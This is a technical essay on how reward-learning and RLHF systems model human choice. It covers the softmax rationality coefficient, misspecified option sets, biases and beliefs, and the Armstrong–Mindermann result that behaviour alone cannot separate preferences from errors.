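### Routes that are nearly the same

Suppose a park has one path to the left of a pond and three to the right, with the three on the right only a metre or two apart. All four paths are equally good. The softmax model gives each path a probability of 1/4, so it predicts that three in four walkers will go right. But if walkers first pick a side, about half will go left. As in Pitis's example of the ten paraphrases, no value of β can correct the prediction.

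Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose a model called LESS that divides the weight of each option by a measure of how many similar options there are:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × r(c)) / Σ s(c, c′)

The similarity s(c, c′) is close to 1 when two options have nearly the same features and close to 0 when they have little in common. The sum includes the option itself, so it is about 3 for each path on the right and 1 for the path on the left. The weights are then 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1, which gives each path on the right a probability of 1/6 and the path on the left 1/2.

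To test the model, the researchers asked people online to choose a route around an obstacle on a grid. One group saw one good route on each side, and 47.5% of them went left. A second group, of 37 people, saw two extra routes on the right. Based on the first group's choices, the softmax model predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, while LESS predicts 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, which differs significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS prediction, although a study of 37 people could have missed a modest effect of the extra routes. People also favoured one of the three routes on the right, which neither model predicted.

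When the paths differ in reward, the extra options distort β̂. Suppose walkers follow LESS with β = 1. If the left path's reward is 1 higher than the others', 73% of walkers take it, and the softmax model needs a β̂ of 2.1 to match. If its reward is 1 lower, 27% take it, and β̂ is about −0.1. The walkers choose the same way in both cases, but they look fairly consistent in the first and slightly worse than random in the second.

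Similar options also affect what a robot learns from a demonstration. Under the softmax model, the robot learns too little from a movement that resembles many others and too much from an unusual one. In simulations, the robot identified the right objective more reliably when it used the same model, LESS or softmax, that the simulated people followed. So the advantage of LESS depends on how much real people group similar options together.

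### Options the person did not have

A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. She doesn't notice that the shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts in dull packaging. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) uses this example to show what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's options. A robot that assumes she compared the two packets infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

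If the robot already knew that she wanted more peanuts for less money, her β̂ would be minus infinity, because she bought the worse of the two packets in its model. But she bought the best packet she had seen. Removing the packet she hadn't seen from the model leaves only one option, so her purchase has a probability of 1 at every value of β, and the robot can learn nothing from it about her rationality.

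Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of such errors in simulated grids, some of whose squares contained lava. The simulated person always demonstrated the best route available to her, so she made no mistakes. One robot knew her real options and another assumed the wrong ones. Regret is the reward that the second robot lost compared with the first, averaged here over 24 cases of each kind:

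| Options the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of her real options | yes | 0.04 |
| All her real options and some others | yes | −0.04 |
| Some of her real options and some others | yes | −0.001 |
| All her real options and some others | no | 0.228 |
| Some of her real options and some others | no | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the wrong set often made no difference to what the robot did. The high average in the last row came from a few extreme cases, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7. In one example of this kind, the person had only poor routes to choose from. The one she demonstrated was longer and crossed more lava than any other route in the robot's set, so the robot concluded that she wanted long routes through lava.

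The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the robot's set and the person's turns one kind of error into the other and reverses the sign of the regret. Regret can be negative because a wrong set can happen to make the robot more confident in the true reward.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of assuming too many options. If the robot's set contains everything the person could have done, it usually includes something worse than what she chose, so the robot is less likely to learn the opposite of the truth. This doesn't help with the shopper, who saw only one packet. The robot's set contained all her options, but her choice was still the worst in the set.

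A person may also rule out options because she understands the task differently. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since "goal" can suggest an end point. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The best route the person considered crossed lava, and the robot learned a badly wrong reward function from it, with a regret of 0.666.

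### Mistaken beliefs about the world

In the video game Lunar Lander, players fire thrusters to land a craft between two flags, and they often crash. The softmax model would normally score their actions using the game's real physics, which makes many of them look like errors. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) instead scores each action by what the player expects it to do. The method searches for the physics under which the player's actions would have been close to the best available.

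The method requires knowing what the player is trying to do. It also requires several tasks, because actions aimed at a single target can always be explained by a belief that every action leads straight to it. The game has nine landing sites, which provided nine tasks with known rewards.

Twelve people played, and the method inferred that they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. This fits the researchers' impression that players underestimated gravity. The system then used the inferred physics to help them. Each time a player pressed a key, it calculated where she expected the craft to go and fired whichever thruster would take it there.

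Players landed significantly more often with this help and crashed significantly less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The improvement suggests that many of the crashes came from false beliefs rather than careless play. But the help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes. Reddy and colleagues compared the help only with unassisted play, so the study doesn't separate the two effects.

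In another simulation, the robot had to learn the person's reward function. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed because it assumed the simulated person knew how her actions worked. Inverse reinforcement learning succeeded once the robot had learned her beliefs about how her actions worked from tasks with known rewards. A method that learned beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

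### What labellers believe about the learner

A person who compares clips of a self-driving car may also be judging what the car would do next. Suppose one clip shows the car taking a short road along a cliff and another shows it taking a longer road inland. Two labellers who both want the car to arrive quickly and safely may prefer different clips. One who expects the trained car to drive perfectly may prefer the cliff road, while one who expects it to swerve now and then should prefer the inland road.

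*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) builds these expectations into the observation model. It keeps the softmax formula for pairs but scores each action by its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the car's usual behaviour from that point. The model takes both the usual behaviour and what follows the action from the labeller's beliefs about how the car drives. A model without these beliefs would have to treat the disagreement between the two labellers as a difference in taste or as noise.

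The researchers tried to change people's beliefs with a video. One group watched a car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, in which the car always drove legally but was faster in one clip and more cautious in the other. After attention checks, the analysis included 46 people from each group.

People who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious clips more strongly than people who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015). In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who saw the crashes is more cautious about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Dandekar and colleagues call the effect small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, and the analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence. The crash video may also have made people care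 more about safety, which would change their preferences as well as their beliefs about the car.

A simulation tested whether training goes better when labellers know how often an agent moves at random. The agent crossed a grid near a cliff, and the labellers were also simulated. When 50% of moves were random, the trained agent earned an average of −7.4 if the labellers knew the rate and −8.5 if they assumed perfect play. When 10% were random, however, it earned 1.5 if they knew the rate and 3.1 if they assumed perfect play. At three of the four rates tested, the agent did best when the labellers knew the rate.

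### Habits and personal style

People also tend to make the same choice each time they face the same situation. The softmax model treats each choice as independent of earlier ones, so it kept predicting the faster route for the man who took the slower one to work every day.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* applies the softmax formula to policies instead of individual choices. A policy is a rule that sets how likely a person is to take each action in every situation, and its probability is

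P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that the policy π can be expected to earn. Good policies are still more likely than bad ones, but the system can now learn which policy a person follows.

Suppose a commuter's policy is to take either the fast road on 90% of days or the slow road on 90% of days, and the formula gives the first policy a probability of 95%. If she takes the slow road on four mornings, the odds of the second policy rise by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561, from 19 to 1 against to about 345 to 1 in favour. The model then gives the slow road a probability of 90% on the fifth morning.

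Laidlaw and Dragan tested the method on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens tested, the ordinary softmax model predicted players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy model did almost as well as a neural network trained on recordings of other players. It had no such recordings and had to learn each player's habits within a game of under three minutes.

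Some habits are harmless, such as always passing an obstacle on the right. Others are mistakes. Some Overcooked players, for example, repeated the same wasteful action whenever they returned to the same spot. The policy model can learn to predict both, but a correct prediction doesn't show whether the player would have preferred to act differently.

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial players to cooperate with a simulated person. Those trained with partners drawn from the policy model did better than those trained with softmax partners. But players that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as players that couldn't, so the benefit may have come from practising with more realistic partners rather than from adapting to an individual. The researchers suggest that players with memory may be harder to train.

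### Systematic bias

The shopper and the labellers may have chosen sensibly given what they knew. A person with a systematic bias does make a mistake, but a model in which all errors are random also describes her incorrectly.

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), Kwon, Biyik and colleagues asked people to build a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. In the laboratory, people chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. A Stanford AI Lab blog post about the work gives 84% for preliminary studies.

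If β is zero or above, the softmax model cannot give the stable tower a probability above 50%. The closest fit is β = 0, which predicts that people choose between the towers at random, despite their clear preference. A β of −1.1 per point would match the 75%, but it would also predict that people almost never take an option worth 10 points more than the alternative. In Kwon and colleagues' separate survey about driving, people took the better option 93% of the time when the expected rewards were far apart.

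The alternative model uses cumulative prospect theory, an account of risky choice from behavioural economics. It replaces each reward and probability with the value the person perceives, then applies the softmax formula. One part of the theory raises gains to a power below 1, so large gains seem smaller than they are. With a power of 0.8 and accurate probabilities, the stable tower has a perceived value of 11.0 and the unstable one 8.3. A β of 0.4 then gives the stable tower a probability of 75%.

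In the driving survey, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light in a rental car that was due back. Running a red light meant a $500 fine, and stopping meant a late fee. Most people stopped whether the light had a 95% or a 5% chance of turning red, even though driving on had the better expected result at 5%. Both models fitted the choices about equally well at 95%, but the risk-aware model fitted them much better at 5%.

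Ten people built towers with a robot that used each model in turn. With the risk-aware model, the robot was less likely to reach for the cup the person wanted, and the pair finished sooner.

These results show that people depart predictably from expected reward, but are weaker evidence that people misperceive rewards and probabilities. In the tower study, Kwon and colleagues fitted each model to the same choices they used to measure its accuracy. Unlike the softmax model, the risk-aware model can give the stable tower a probability above 50%, so it was bound to fit better. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that its extra parameters could lead to overfitting when data are scarce.

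Choosing the stable tower may not be a mistake. It gives up only 1 point on average, and someone might reasonably prefer a certain 20 points to a one-in-five chance of 105, a preference that the reward function leaves out. The case for calling the choice an error is stronger in the laboratory, where the researchers encouraged people to earn as many points as possible. The Linda problem is a clearer example of bias because no preference could make the popular answer correct.

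When the choice really is a mistake, the rationality reading and the model-confidence reading are both right. The person falls short of her own standard in a way the model has no term for. Adding that term raises β̂, as adding wet ground did for the flawless walker, even though this person keeps making the same mistake.

### A coefficient that varies by situation

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* models bias by letting β vary between states, on the idea that people find some parts of a task harder than others. The model multiplies each state's cost by that state's β before adding up the results. This can make a worse route the most likely one, which a single positive β cannot do.

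Suppose one route to a door has a cost of 3, all of it in the kitchen, and another has a cost of 2, all of it in the hall. If β is 0.1 in the kitchen and 1 in the hall, the weighted costs are 0.3 and 2, and the model gives the kitchen route a probability of 85%. Someone could behave this way because they give little attention to costs in the kitchen, or because their β is 1 everywhere and the kitchen route's actual cost to them is only 0.3.

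The model can't distinguish these two explanations using data from one person. The paper therefore proposes fitting it to data from several people who share a reward function but differ in where they are careless. If everyone were equally careless in the kitchen, though, they could still appear not to mind going through it. The paper describes planned tests on recordings of 88 Overcooked players but reports no results from them. Its only result comes from an informal test on a simple grid, where the method recovered the values used to generate the simulated behaviour.

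### Five reasons for taking the slow road

A commuter who takes the slower of two roads could be doing so for any of these reasons:

| Case | Why she takes the slow road | Did she make a mistake? | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | She missed the turning this morning | Yes, with no pattern | Nothing, since β allows for it |
| Systematic bias | She knows the fast road is rarely blocked but gives the risk too much weight | Yes, in a predictable direction | A term for how she weighs risks |
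| Hidden reason | She likes to drive past the sea | No | A term for the view in the reward function |
| Wrong option set | She drives a lorry, and the fast road has a low bridge | No | A set of options without the fast road |
| False belief | She thinks the fast road is closed | About the road, but her choice follows from her belief | Her beliefs in place of the facts |

The cases can overlap. The shopper who missed the cheaper peanuts had fewer options than the robot assumed, but we could also say that she falsely believed there was only one packet. A habit can begin as a false belief and continue after the person learns the truth. If the driver who thinks the road is closed also likes the view on the route she takes, telling her the road is open would correct her belief without changing her route.

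## Whether behaviour alone can separate human error from model error

All five explanations predict that the commuter takes the slow road, so an observer who sees only which road she takes can't tell which explanation is right. A longer record would also show what she does in the rain, on holidays and when the fast road is jammed. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even a perfect record of what a person would do in every situation doesn't reveal what she wants, unless the observer also assumes something about how people get from wants to actions.

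### One policy and many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function, R, which represents what she wants, and a planner, p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and carelessness. An observer sees only the policy, π = p(R), so any planner and reward function that together produce this policy are compatible with her behaviour.

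Suppose a commuter takes the fast road on weekdays and the slow road by the sea at weekends. The natural explanation is that she wants to be at work on time, likes the view and plans well. These pairs produce the same policy:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since every action has a reward of 0 | She follows her weekly pattern whatever her wants are |
| To follow the pattern for its own sake, with a reward of 1 for each action that fits it and 0 for any other | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
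| To break the pattern, with a reward of −1 for each action that fits it and 0 for any other | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

The planner in the first row ignores the reward function it is given, so it would produce the same policy from any other. This is enough to prove the theorem that, for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The second row describes a perfectly rational agent with odd preferences, and the third describes an anti-rational agent with the opposite preferences.

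The observer can in this way reverse any explanation that combines a planner p with a reward function R. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so both pairs predict the same behaviour. The observer can therefore always say that the person wants to maximise −R and is as bad at it as she seemed to be good at maximising R.

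In the softmax model, changing the sign of both β and every reward also leaves the predictions unchanged. A designer can rule out the reversed explanation by allowing only positive values of β, but this is an assumption, because the person's choices fit both explanations equally well.

A system that acts on the wrong explanation can do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy the system adopts, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour gives that policy at least half of the worst possible regret.

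### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

The pairs in the table look contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Their argument has two steps:

1. A program that contains a compatible planner and reward function needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to produce the policy. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
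2. Each pair in the table takes a program for the policy and a few extra instructions. So these pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

The reversed explanation is also cheap, because it adds only two minus signs to the original.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the right explanation is much more complex than the contrived ones. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. A person's policy also doesn't determine which of their habits count as biases, because people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and even one person's view can change between occasions.

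Even if the right explanation were as simple as the contrived ones, simplicity would give little reason to choose it. The argument does allow small differences in program length, however. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit in its program, so a ten-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000. Simplicity might therefore favour the commuter's real wants over their opposites, but this would depend on the programming language.

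### The premises and the replies

The result is stronger because it assumes the observer knows the whole policy, which is more than she could learn from any real data set. The proof uses deterministic policies, though Armstrong and Mindermann note that the same setting can imitate random-looking behaviour.

The result about simplicity also requires a "reasonable" language, one that can express operations such as negation briefly. Someone could design a language that expresses the correct pair as a single symbol, but they would have to know the correct pair first.

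One reply is to count running time as well as length. This does not rule out the first pair in the table, which runs about as fast as the policy. Another is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes all three pairs, but an observer could still use one pair in some situations and another in the rest. Nothing suggests that the right explanation would be simpler than such a mixture.

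A more serious objection is that people infer each other's wants every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people share normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they did not learn from observation alone. On this view, the theorem doesn't rule out learning what people want, but it does mean a designer can't expect the data to supply the observation model.

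Observing a person's thought process might also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob's cards are probably weaker than hers. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confident play that his cards are stronger. Someone who could read her thoughts as a program would see whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob. To learn this from her brain, they would first have to work out which activity represents "Bob's cards", which requires further assumptions.

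### Reward, attention and defaults

Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner at all, so a narrower and more realistic family might seem to avoid the problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that a family with only three quantities per comparison does not. In this model a labeller compares two responses, A and B, and the logarithm of the odds that she prefers A is

log odds = η + β × Δ

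Here Δ is how much better A is than B by her own standards after full deliberation. The multiplier β, which is never negative, represents how much of that difference she notices and can vary between comparisons. The default, η, covers influences such as a preference for the first response or the more fluent one. Xing bases the formula on rational inattention but adopts it as an assumption, because the theory yields it exactly only under particular conditions.

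Suppose labellers prefer A 73% of the time, which means log odds of 1. All of these explanations fit:

| Δ | β | η | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | A is somewhat better, and labellers notice |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | A is far better, but the difference is hard to see |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | The responses are equally good, and A's style is more appealing |
| −2 | 1 | 3 | B is better, but A's style outweighs the difference |

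Xing's proposition generalises the table. For any rewards and any amounts of attention, setting η = log odds − β × Δ for each pair makes the model reproduce every observed frequency exactly. Comparisons alone, however many there are, therefore cannot separate reward, attention and defaults.

If every default is zero, attention must equal the log odds divided by Δ. Since attention can't be negative, A must be the better response, but the size of the difference remains unknown. Xing also shows that each answer carries information only about the sum η + β × Δ, so repeating the question would not reveal its parts.

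When labellers split evenly between two responses, the responses may be equally good, or one may contain a serious mistake that labellers rarely notice. A standard reward model treats both cases as a tie.

The proposition assumes that attention and defaults can vary freely between pairs, but an experiment can sometimes restrict them. If the only default is a preference for whichever response comes first, swapping the order changes the sign of η. Averaging the log odds for the two orders then cancels η and leaves β × Δ. Averaging would not cancel a preference for fluent writing, because A is equally fluent in either position.

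### Confident mistakes from a narrow model

A designer who fixes a narrow observation model may get a wrong answer. In a 2017 essay on misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. They simulated two observers. One assumed that Alice chooses optimally apart from an unknown amount of softmax noise. The other also considered that she might be a hyperbolic discounter, someone who gives disproportionate weight to the near future.

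After Alice had waited six days, the first observer was very confident that the task mattered less to her than the tedium of doing it. When she finished on the ninth day, the observer's estimate returned almost to where it had started. A noiseless optimal agent would have worked on the first day or not at all, so the observer could explain the whole sequence only by assuming a lot of noise. It in effect inferred a low β for someone who had procrastinated in an entirely regular way. The second observer never became confident that Alice didn't care about the task.

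Choosing the model that predicts best would not reliably prevent such mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boredom predicts 99 days correctly, while a model with the right goal but a few wrong details might predict only 98. They acknowledge that the right goal might also explain finer details of how she works, which would favour the model that includes it. But they note that language models with no explicit grammar had predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure, although linguists had reason to expect the opposite.

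A robot that infers β along with the objective can at least detect that its model fits the person badly. Bobu and colleagues take low confidence in every objective as a sign that the hypothesis space is too small, but a faulty observation model would also lower β. If a woman always guides the cup a little to the left, the designer could improve the fit by adding a preference for the left to the possible objectives, or by adding a leftward drift of the hand to the observation model. The model would predict the same demonstrations with either change, and β̂ could rise by the same amount. But the robot would carry cups to the left after the first change and correct for the drift after the second.

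### Learning the bias from data

Instead of guessing which bias people have, a designer could try to learn their planner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they had to add assumptions. They always assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. They then added one of two further assumptions:

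- The demonstrator is close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.
- The system knows the demonstrator's rewards in some tasks. The network learned the planner from those tasks, and the system used it to infer the rewards in others.

All the demonstrators were simulated. They moved around small grids with walls and seven rewarded or penalised squares. Some chose perfectly, while others were short-sighted, tempted by nearby rewards or wrong about the risk of slipping. Each type also had a noisy version, which made twelve in all. Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn if it used the inferred reward function:

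| What the network learned or assumed about the demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choice | 67.0% |
| Assumed softmax choice | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner, starting close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner with neither further assumption | 2.6% |

The last row is consistent with the theorem. Without assuming that the demonstrator chose well, the system found planners and rewards that fitted the demonstrations, but the rewards were nearly useless. It still predicted well. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, this version predicted 72% of the perfect demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started close to optimal, even though the latter's rewards earned far more. Accurate prediction, even in new surroundings, is therefore weak evidence that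 a system has found what someone wants.

Shah and colleagues are cautious about learning planners because the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm. For the perfect demonstrator, the exact algorithm scored 98.1%, while the learned planners scored between 86% and 87%. The exact algorithm, which assumed perfect choice, beat the planner learned from known rewards for all six noise-free demonstrators, but it lost for five of the six noisy ones, scoring as little as 8.7%. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether the assumptions hold for human planning. Shah and colleagues call the first assumption strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks.

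### Evidence that narrows the explanations

In practice, an observer usually considers a few explanations and looks for evidence that would distinguish between them. Each kind of evidence depends on its own assumption.

Patterns in the residuals, the differences between observed and predicted choice shares, can help separate model error from human error. The careless walker and the flawless walker had the same β̂, but only the flawless walker's choices departed from the predicted shares in a regular way. This test works only if whatever the model omits shows up in something the observer recorded. With a single pair of options, there is often no pattern to find, because some value of β will match any split between them if their rewards differ.

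Comparing three options allows a further check. If labellers follow the softmax formula with one β and no defaults, the log odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to the log odds of A over C. In an example from Xing, labellers prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, so they should prefer A to C 92% of the time. They do so only 60% of the time, because they pay less attention to that comparison. The majority chooses the better option in every pair, yet a standard reward model fitted to these figures ranks B above A.

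Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. The inconsistencies accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). Counting ties as half a win for each side raised the p-value to 0.06. The votes also came from many people using different prompts, and pooling them can create inconsistencies even if each voter is consistent. The test can reject a single reward scale for the pooled votes, but it can't identify why that scale fails.

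Repeated identical choices make noise an unlikely explanation. If the commuter takes the slow road every morning, the cause could still be a bias, a habit, a false belief or a love of the sea. The test also assumes that her situation is the same each time, not just that it looks the same in the observer's records. The flawless walker's case breaks this assumption, because her choices depend on the weather and look random to anyone who doesn't record it.

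Raising the stakes can help show what a model has left out. Suppose that in the model the fast road is worth 1 more than the slow road and β is 1, but the model omits the slow road's sea view, which is worth 2 to the commuter. She then takes the fast road on 27% of days. If an important meeting raises the fast road's advantage in the model from 1 to 5, she takes it 95% of the time. Without the view, the model would need a β of −1 to match the first figure, and would then predict less than 1% for the second. Raising the stakes would make no difference if she drives a lorry and the fast road has a low bridge, or if she believes the road is closed.

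Raising the stakes can therefore distinguish ordinary noise from a competing influence of limited strength, and both from an option that she doesn't have or doesn't think she has. It cannot show whether the competing influence is a want or a bias, because a default of −2 in Xing's formula gives the same 27% and 95% as the view. The test also assumes that she values the meeting as much as the observer thinks, and that the higher stakes don't change how much attention she pays.

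Observing a person in a new situation can help separate what she wants from her mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that she knew the opening hours would infer that she wanted a walk. Watching her when the café is open would help, provided that her wants and her way of choosing stay the same. Similarly, a woman who guides a cup to the left may prefer that movement, or her hand may drift. She could instead pick a finished movement on a screen, where drift would have no effect. If she still picks movements to the left, she probably prefers them.

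Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) similarly argue in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that testing a travel model on journeys left out of the fitting shows only whether it predicts the same kinds of traveller on the same network. To find out whether the model has recovered travellers' preferences, researchers need an intervention, such as a new toll or a road closure, or data generated with known parameters. Otherwise, a flexible reward function can fit the effects of recording errors and missing options as if they were preferences. Tran and colleagues found only limited evidence from real interventions.

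If an observer knows what reward someone is pursuing in one task, she can measure that person's errors and use the result to interpret their choices in another task. This assumes that people adopt the reward they are given and make similar errors in both tasks. The second assumption may not hold, since players' noise levels barely carried over from one learning game to another.

Xing analysed a task of this kind, in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known. The estimated effect of one unit of difference varied sixfold between participants. A single answer carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but response times carried some, averaging 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Response times might therefore reveal more about a comparison than extra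 answers would. The study doesn't show that response times can separate a true tie from a difference the labeller missed, because she might find both equally hard.

An observer can ask the person why she made a choice. If a commuter says she thought the road was closed, her answer rules out several explanations, provided she knows her own reasons and reports them honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their values change with the order of the questions, and that people overlook some of their own biases. Formally, an answer is one more piece of behaviour, so interpreting it requires an assumption about how people's words relate to what they want.

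Steinhardt and Evans discuss the related idea of relying on choices people make after thinking for a long time, consulting experts or trying out the options. This assumes that reflection brings choices closer to a person's values. They consider it a plausible link between behaviour and values, but say it remains difficult to turn into a safe and practical algorithm.

### What more data can settle

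If two explanations predict different behaviour, an observer can separate them by collecting enough answers. Xing calculates how many answers an observer needs to learn which of two responses is better, assuming she already knows the labellers' attention and they have no defaults. For a reward difference of 1 and an error rate of at most 5%, she needs at least 4 answers at β = 1 and 325 at β = 0.1. At low values of β, doubling attention cuts this minimum to about a quarter, so helping labellers notice the difference may be cheaper than hiring more of them.

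Long-term plans are hard to study for a different reason. Steinhardt and Evans point out that learning about a plan takes a long record of one person, while companies often have short records of many people. Even a long online record may show a student reading course notes every night but omit the exam. Researchers could collect better records with enough time and the student's consent. The inaccuracy of Shah and colleagues' network is also an engineering problem, and they expect better planners to reduce it.

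If two explanations predict the same actions in every situation, no amount of behaviour can show which is correct. An observer can choose between them only by adding an assumption. Some assumptions are easy to accept, such as requiring the rationality coefficient β to be positive, which rules out anti-rational agents.

In a harder case, Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. He may value smoking, or he may be addicted and in denial about the risks. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately across a wide range of situations, so a standard method would accept that theory. Steinhardt and Evans think an assistant should still avoid offering him cigarettes at random moments. People judge such cases from their experience of addiction, and Steinhardt and Evans doubt that a designer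 could easily formalise that judgement as a modelling assumption.

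## How the coefficient affects the values that are learned

A designer who can't tell whether a low β comes from the person or from the model still has to learn something from her choices. The calculation is the same on both readings. A system that is unsure of β finds the probability of each reward function by averaging over the possible values of β:

P(reward | choices) ∝ P(reward) × Σ P(β) × P(choices | reward, β)

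Two designers who use the same likelihood and the same prior on β reach the same posterior over rewards, even if one calls β the person's rationality and the other calls it confidence in the model.

The two readings of β affect what a system learns when they lead designers to build different systems. For example, designers might use one β for each labeller or one for each kind of situation. Suppose a labeller has given many answers about medicine that fit the model badly, and now compares two responses about cooking, A and B. A system with one β per labeller would apply her low β, say 0.1, to the cooking question, while a system with one β per situation would set a new value, perhaps 2. If the system initially assigns equal probability to A being better by 1 and B being better by 1, and she picks A, the probability that A is better rises to 52.5% at β = 0.1 and to 88% at β = 2.

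A designer's response to a fall in β also depends on how they interpret it. A designer who treats β as a measure of rationality keeps the form of the reward function and might give the labeller more time or rely on someone else. A designer who treats it as a measure of model confidence looks for a missing feature, option or belief, then recalculates the posterior from the old answers, which can have much more influence under the repaired model.

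### A coefficient for each labeller

Some systems give each labeller a separate β. Horter and colleagues cite Barnett and colleagues and Yamagata and colleagues on labellers who differ in rationality, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman on labellers who differ in expertise. If all the labellers want the same thing, separate coefficients let the system learn more from the consistent ones.

However, labellers whose preferences differ from most people's can look inconsistent. Suppose the two responses in each pair differ by one point in accuracy and one point in length, and in nothing else. Most labellers like accurate, long responses, so the fitted reward is accuracy plus length. One labeller likes accurate, short responses. When one response is both more accurate and longer, the model gives it a reward 2 points higher, but the two differences cancel out for her and she picks each response equally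 often. When one response is more accurate and the other is longer, she always picks the accurate one, but the model gives both the same reward, so it assigns her choice a probability of 50% at any β.

The best fit for her is therefore β = 0, at which the system ignores her answers. If everyone shared one β, her answers would at least lower the fitted weight on length. Learning her preferences requires a separate reward function for her rather than a separate β.

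### Two ways to learn less from a choice

Suppose the system is deciding whether A is better than B by 2 or B is better than A by 2. If the person chooses A, the odds that A is better rise by a factor of exp(2β). The logarithm of that factor, 2β, measures the evidence in nats. β therefore acts as a weight on evidence, and halving it halves the evidence that the choice provides.

When a model may be wrong, statisticians can reduce the weight of evidence more directly by tempering, which means raising the likelihood to a power, η (eta), before multiplying it by the prior. At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and at η = 0 the data have no effect.

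In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) show why tempering can help. They fitted curves to data in which about half the points were scattered around a flat line, which was the right answer, and the rest lay at a single spot exactly on it. The model wrongly assumed equal scatter everywhere. With 100 points and curves of up to 50 terms, ordinary Bayesian updating overfitted and predicted badly, while raising the likelihood to a power of about 0.4 gave very good predictions. In their main experiments, ordinary updating favoured ever more complex curves as the amount of data grew, so when a model is wrong, the posterior does not always settle on the version closest to the truth.

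Lowering β and lowering η are not equivalent. The table gives the evidence, in nats, from one choice of A:

| Possibilities the system compares | β = 1, η = 1 | β halved | η halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better by 2, or B better by 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A better by 2, or no difference | 0.566 | 0.380 | 0.283 |

They differ in the second row because halving β changes the model's prediction, while halving η keeps the prediction and gives it less weight. Suppose labellers prefer A 73% of the time. At β = 1 the best-fitting difference in reward is 1, and at β = 0.5 it is 2. If the designer keeps β at 1 and halves η, the best-fitting difference is still 1, but the estimate is less certain.

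A low β assumes that people often choose the worse option, whereas a low η only gives their choices less influence. A designer who doubts the model but has no reason to think people choose carelessly would express that doubt better by lowering η.

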